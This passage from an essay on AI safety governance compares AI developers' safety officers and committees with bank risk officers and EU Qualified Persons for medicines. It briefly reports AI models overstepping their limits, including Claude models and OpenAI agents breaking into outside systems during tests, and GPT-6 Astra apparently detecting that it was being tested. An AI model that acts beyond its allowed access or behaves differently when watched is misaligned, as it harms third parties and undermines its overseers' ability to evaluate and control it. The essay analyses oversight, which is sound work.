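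### Anthropic's halts in July and August 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

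The officer's part in this is unclear. Halting work does not require the officer's approval, so managers or security staff could have halted it on their own. Resuming the paused training may have required approval, depending on whether the officer, who interprets the policy, counted resuming as a "relevant" development decision.

The breaches also raise a question about the officer's monitoring role, because some of the faulty tests took place about three months before Anthropic disclosed them. The officer could not have acted if the company had not noticed the breaches, but if it noticed them before disclosure, when the officer learned of them matters a great deal. Staff who run hacking evaluations may see them as routine tests that the policy doesn't cover, just as the people testing Sol at OpenAI were not launching a product.

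### Should a company make these decisions alone?

Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to drop GPT-6.1 Astra and deserves credit for it, but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. His argument is partly about OpenAI and partly about companies in general.

Jackson writes that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to keep its models contained and has been slow to admit it. When its agents got into Australian government medical data, the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. Any developer earns more if it has the best model on the market. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, Anthropic could use the delay to gain ground, and Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have huge incentives to release their latest models despite safety concerns. Jackson therefore wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

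Altman told Fortune that he would be happy to stand in front of investors and announce a decision "extremely against your financial interest" for the good of humanity. The GPT-6.1 decision makes this easier to believe, but the promise is his alone and doesn't bind OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic gave up its own promise to pause partly because its competitors had not made one.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks companies should manage any safety risks themselves. Others warn that restrictions on AI research could let China overtake the United States. These objections would be stronger against a general slowdown than against a government check on a single model with known faults, such as GPT-6.1.

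A better reply is that a government would not necessarily be stricter. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model while Trump was dismissing worries about AI as a "hoax". US officials had reviewed Astra and, according to Brockman, wanted no changes. If an administration like that had to license every model, it might approve nearly all of them, and a developer could then point to the licence when something went wrong. The developer's own staff might also check less carefully, as some people do when they know someone else will check the same thing.

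But Jackson's argument doesn't depend on governments being stricter than companies. A licence would allow a release without requiring one, so OpenAI could still have cancelled GPT-6.1. Adding a second body that can refuse a release makes a dangerous release more likely only if the company relaxes its own checks by more than the second body makes up for. The British institute's results on Astra suggest that government testers can find problems that a developer's published tests understate, though the institute had no power to act on what it found.

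Relying on companies alone is hard to defend, but requiring government approval before release would help only if the people running the process could do it well. They would need technical staff, access to models before release, and some protection from ministers who want their country to win the AI race. Such a system would also take years to build, and until then only the people in named safety roles at the companies can stop a model before its release.

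### What the record can show

The public record is better at showing what happened to a model than at showing who decided it.

| Decision | Gate | Who decided, as far as is public | Still undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 additions and GPT-4 Turbo, 2022–2023 | Deployment Safety Board review | Disputed | The board's rules and minutes |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 standard, narrowed eight days earlier | Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer | Whether the protections met the earlier wording |
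| OpenAI's training restart, 28 August 2026 | New security requirements for training | OpenAI | Who approved the restart |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Safeguards for a Critical model | Leadership, with the committee reported to have the final say | What the committee saw and whether it set conditions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September 2026 | An unpublished bar for alignment | OpenAI | Whether the committee took part |
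| Anthropic's halts, July and August 2026 | Not stated | Anthropic | The officer's part in the halts and the restart |

A halt that management also wanted does not test an approval right, because the work would have stopped anyway. Management may have wanted all of the 2026 halts. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's management had obvious reasons to pause, and Altman and his chief scientist both talked publicly about being willing to slow down.

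A single halt reveals little about whether a safety committee is independent. Suppose an outsider thinks a committee is equally likely to be independent or a rubber stamp. Management holds back 20% of models on its own, and an independent committee would stop another 10%, so the halt rate would be 30% with an independent committee and 20% with a rubber stamp. After one halt, the chance that the committee is independent rises only from 50% to 60% (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2)). After one release, it falls to about 47%. Pushing it above 90% would take six halts in a row, which would soon leave the company without models to sell.

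Private refusals are also missing from the record. If a committee told executives in a meeting that a model wasn't ready, and they agreed to spend another month on it before anyone announced a date, outsiders would see an ordinary launch. A committee may influence executives even without refusing anything, because they might not propose a release they expect it to reject. A role that never blocks anything could therefore be either very strong or useless.

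When the two sides clash, the public may find out years later, if at all. The Bing trial became public only in 2024, and Hagey's account of Toner's request for the paperwork came out in 2025. Both disclosures depended on people who had left or were willing to talk, so it is too early to say what OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's officer did in the summer of 2026.

Companies could make the record more useful without revealing secrets by publishing the date each role approved a release or restart and whether it attached conditions. When Christiano joined the committee, he wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and all other developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can't yet judge his own committee's decisions that way.

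Outside assessors may help a little. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

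Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. To publish something it learned in conversation with employees, Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The four claims Apollo will assess concern whether the models work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, not whether anyone at OpenAI could stop a launch that Altman wanted.

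## What named roles achieved in banking and medicines

Banks and drug makers have named responsible people for much longer than AI developers, so their experience can help show whether doing so changes behaviour. Banks with powerful risk officers fared better in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. But when an American law forced other banks to appoint a risk officer, researchers found no reduction in risk.

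### Strong risk officers and safer banks

A bank's chief risk officer is the executive who monitors all the risks the bank takes, from home loans to trading. The officer belongs to the second of the three lines of defence, a model that the EU's Code of Practice draws on. Traders and lenders can earn large bonuses while a risky bet is paying off, so the officer often has to restrain colleagues who are making money. A safety officer at an AI developer may similarly have to delay a profitable model.

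Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Together they held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, the researchers combined six measures into a single score:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether the officer ranked as an executive officer
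- whether the officer was one of the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

Two of the measures use pay because it is a visible sign of status. By 2008 all the companies had a risk officer of some kind, but even in 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them.

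The researchers then looked at tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. If a company's score rose by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), its tail risk was 13.2% lower the next year, which would cut the average loss on those days from 4.7% to about 4.1%. The difference was only 5.4% when they compared different companies instead of following each one over time.

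Companies with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. But the officer may not be the main reason. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were linked mainly to the board's oversight. Over the longer period, neither measure alone was significantly linked to tail risk once they followed each company over time.

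### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined 372 US banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. The banks' shares lost 38% on average between July 2007 and December 2008, and banks with a risk officer on the executive board did no better than the rest.

For 85 mostly larger banks, the researchers also found out whom the officer reported to. Banks whose officer reported to the board had share returns about 24 percentage points higher than similar banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower. The average loss among the 85 was 26%. On these estimates, $100 invested in a typical bank would have shrunk to about $98 if the officer reported to the board and $46 if the officer reported to the chief executive.

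These differences are very large, but they come from only 13 banks. The officer reported to the board in seven and to the chief executive in six, so one or two unusual banks could have produced much of the result. Share prices also measure shareholders' losses, which may be quite different from the harm to depositors or the public.

In the same study, having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting the committee held that year with returns about 4.8 points higher. A committee would therefore have had to meet at least seven times a year (31 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 6.5) for its bank to do better than one with no risk committee. The average committee met about four times.

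### What happened when the law required a risk officer

A bank whose directors dislike risk may hire a powerful risk officer and also make fewer risky loans. In that case, the officer would not be the reason for the safer lending. Aebi and colleagues had no reliable way to rule this out.

Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence that banks' attitudes to risk persist. Banks with the highest tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the next decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Because these attitudes could affect both risk management and tail risk, the researchers predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of a similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998, which the bank itself did not choose. Higher predicted scores were still linked to lower tail risk. This is better evidence of cause and effect,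 but it assumes that the behaviour of similar banks had no other connection with a bank's later risk.

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a cleaner test possible. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. Some banks already met these requirements, and others had to change. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared how risk changed in the two groups. If risk fell equally in both, the new officers and committees probably made no difference.

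*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a later version of the study, with data up to 2018. The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis with different measures and methods. The new posts and committees significantly reduced risk in 3% of them, significantly increased it in 14%, and had no significant effect in 83%. They concluded that the requirement had no significant causal effect on risk.

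The result is weaker evidence against risk officers than it sounds. The researchers could see whether a bank had an officer, but not whether the officer had the right experience or really reported to the committee. A bank can comply with the law by appointing an officer and then ignore that person. There were also too few banks near the $50 billion line to compare those just above it with those just below. Balasubramanyan and colleagues see their findings as complementing those of Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured how strong a bank's risk management was.

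Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found the same pattern for committees. Risk did not fall at banks that the Dodd-Frank Act forced to set up a risk committee, while banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially if the members had more risk expertise. Interviews suggested that the committees actively monitored management, though tasks imposed by regulators limited this work.

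If AI developers resemble banks, a law that only requires them to appoint a safety officer may achieve little. Illinois's plan to have auditors check whether senior safety staff have real power looks more promising, because the officers firms were forced to appoint may have lacked it.

### How a risk officer can increase risk

A risk officer can also make a bank less careful. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin 2017, with Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung) starts from the fact that many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century and their holdings of new, complex derivatives then rose sharply. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a pool of mortgages.

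The three sociologists suggest two reasons. The first is that the officers favoured derivatives because they wanted to maximise profit for a given amount of risk. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association statement that the officers shrank banks' financial cushions because a margin for error "didn't serve shareholders". The second reason is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks. Managers may have let down their guard because the bank now had someone in charge of risk. The product managers who assumed that an ethics unit was dealing with responsible AI may have made a similar mistake.

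This finding and Ellul and Yerramilli's, which covers almost the same years, could both be true despite seeming to contradict each other. The sociologists looked at whether a bank appointed an officer and how many derivatives it then used, while Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how powerful the officer and the committee were and how much the shares fell on bad days. A weak officer could encourage the use of derivatives at one bank while a strong one prevented large losses at another.

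Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could face the same temptation as these bankers. Since February 2026, the officer and the chief executive have weighed a model's benefits against its risks, with few fixed limits. An officer who sees the job as getting the most benefit for an acceptable risk might gradually give up safety margins that a stricter rule would have protected.

Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a risk committee when a flawed trading strategy in London cost it $6 billion. One case cannot show that the roles are useless, since they may have prevented other losses that nobody heard about.

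### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the financial crisis, British regulators struggled to hold senior bankers to account, partly because so many decisions had gone through committees. The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms, makes individuals answer for particular parts of the business. It works in three steps:

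1. A regulator must approve a person before he or she takes a senior management job, including that of chief risk officer. It can refuse anyone it considers unfit.
2. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a document that sets out what he or she is in charge of. Banks must also keep a map of these responsibilities, which makes gaps easier to spot.
3. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager in charge of that area. It has to prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent or stop the breach.

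Suppose a British bank loses customers' data because nobody tested a new computer system. The manager responsible for technology could defend herself by showing that she had ordered the tests, asked for the results and delayed the launch when they didn't arrive. She would be in trouble if she had approved the launch without asking about the tests. Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the requirement before the regime began.

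The regime also makes long vacancies difficult. When it started, a person without approval could normally cover for a senior manager for no more than 12 weeks, though regulators proposed relaxing this limit in 2025. By comparison, OpenAI apparently went about ten months without a Head of Preparedness.

Regulators have publicly punished few senior managers for failures of oversight. The clearest case is Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that locked many customers out of their accounts when it moved to a new computer system in 2018. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regime's two regulators, fined him £81,620 for not making sure that TSB's supplier was ready. In a better-known case, regulators fined Barclays' chief executive Jes Staley £642,430 in 2018, but that was for trying to identify a whistleblower.

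The small number of fines under the UK's Senior Managers Regime could mean that managers now take more care, or that cases are too hard to prove. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, a large majority of the senior managers surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. But managers have good reason to give their regulator an encouraging answer, and the survey had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime. The evidence that the regime made banks safer is therefore weaker than the evidence on American risk officers, even though the regime's rules are stronger.

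No AI developer's safety officer has a comparable duty. The American state laws fine the company, not the individual, and the EU's Code of Practice doesn't make the executive who monitors risk personally liable.

### The Qualified Person in medicines

Before a drug maker in the EU can sell a batch of medicine, a named expert called a Qualified Person must certify that the company made and tested the batch according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation. Regulators grant this licence after reviewing the evidence on the medicine's safety and benefits. The Qualified Person records the certification in a register that inspectors can examine. Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines, requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person available at all times.

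A Qualified Person has an approval right in the strict sense, because the company may not sell a batch of medicine without her certificate. The chief executive can't sign in her place unless he is a Qualified Person himself.

A Qualified Person normally needs a university degree of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or biology. She also needs two years of practical experience with an authorised manufacturer, or less if her degree took longer. National authorities can take action against her if she neglects her duties, and may suspend her while they investigate. Some countries also have criminal penalties.

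The directive doesn't forbid a company to dismiss its Qualified Person. But the company must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces her unexpectedly, and it can't sell any batch until another Qualified Person certifies it. The replacement would face the same personal consequences for a false certificate, so dismissing someone who refuses to sign helps the company only if the next person is willing to take that risk.

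It is hard to measure how much safer Qualified Persons make medicines, because the EU has required them since the 1970s and there are no similar European manufacturers without them to compare. American rules give the power to reject a batch to a company's quality control unit instead of one certified person, and American medicines are not obviously less reliable. This suggests that the power to reject may matter more than who holds it, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

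### A tablet has a specification

The Qualified Person has a much clearer question to answer than an AI safety officer. If a painkiller's authorisation requires each tablet to contain between 475 and 525 milligrams of the active ingredient, a batch averaging 440 fails. The regulator has already decided whether the painkiller is worth its side effects, so the Qualified Person doesn't have to.

An officer deciding whether to release a new AI model also has to do the regulator's job, because there is no approved model to compare it with and no agreed limit on how much the model may help someone who wants to build a weapon. The company can also change its own standard, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. A drug maker, by contrast, needs the regulator's consent for any major change to a medicine's authorisation.

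Unlike a medicine, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

Still, the Qualified Person's job requires judgment, because tests on finished tablets can miss faults. If 1% of the tablets in a batch are faulty, a test of 20 has only about an 18% chance of including a faulty one (1 − 0.99²⁰). She therefore relies heavily on records of how the company made the batch, and has to decide whether an unexpected problem on the production line matters.

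AI developers could copy this part of the job now. A named person could certify three things before each release:

- The testers examined the version that customers will get, or the company has explained why any differences don't matter.
- The protections described in the company's risk assessment are switched on.
- The report includes every test the company planned, including the ones with awkward results.

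The same person could certify, before a dangerous test, that the models cannot reach the internet. OpenAI might have found the weakness that let its agents attack Hugging Face if someone had needed proof of isolation before signing. But such a certificate could not show that the tests could reveal every danger, so someone would still have to judge whether the model was safe enough.

### Where the authority comes from

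Four things give the older posts in banking and medicines their authority: a way to bypass the chief executive, a personal legal duty, an agreed standard, and some protection from dismissal. The two strongest AI roles have only some of these.

| Source of authority | Bank chief risk officer | Qualified Person | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
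| Way past the chief executive | In large US banks, also reports to the board's risk committee | Certifies alone, in a register open to inspectors | No guaranteed route if the two disagree | Sits above the chief executive |
| Personal legal duty | In the UK, to take reasonable steps | To certify each batch properly | None specific to the post | Members' general duties as directors |
| Agreed standard | Partly, through capital rules and the bank's own limits | The marketing authorisation | Mostly a judgement of risks and benefits | OpenAI's mission, with no fixed test |
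| Protection from dismissal | In Switzerland, only the governing body can remove the officer | The company can't sell without a certificate from one | None published | The for-profit company can't replace members |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has none of the four in any strong form. Its standard is open-ended, and leadership chooses its members for one-year terms. Google DeepMind's councils must approve some releases, but the company has not said publicly who can remove their members.

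Protection from dismissal is probably the easiest feature to copy. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA (2017), makes a bank's governing body responsible for appointing and removing the chief risk officer and chief executive. Anthropic's board could adopt the same rule for its officer without a new law. The rule would help most if the directors were willing to support the officer against the chief executive, whose sister is one of the directors.

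A personal legal duty is harder to justify, because it seems unfair to punish someone for failing to meet a standard that doesn't exist. The British regime partly solves this by judging the manager's conduct and not only the result. A regulator could ask whether a safety officer read the original test results, demanded missing tests and put her objections in writing, even if nobody agreed on how dangerous the model was. But the regulator would need to know what a reasonable officer does. British regulators could draw on decades of banking practice, while only a handful of companies have ever had to decide whether to release a frontier model.
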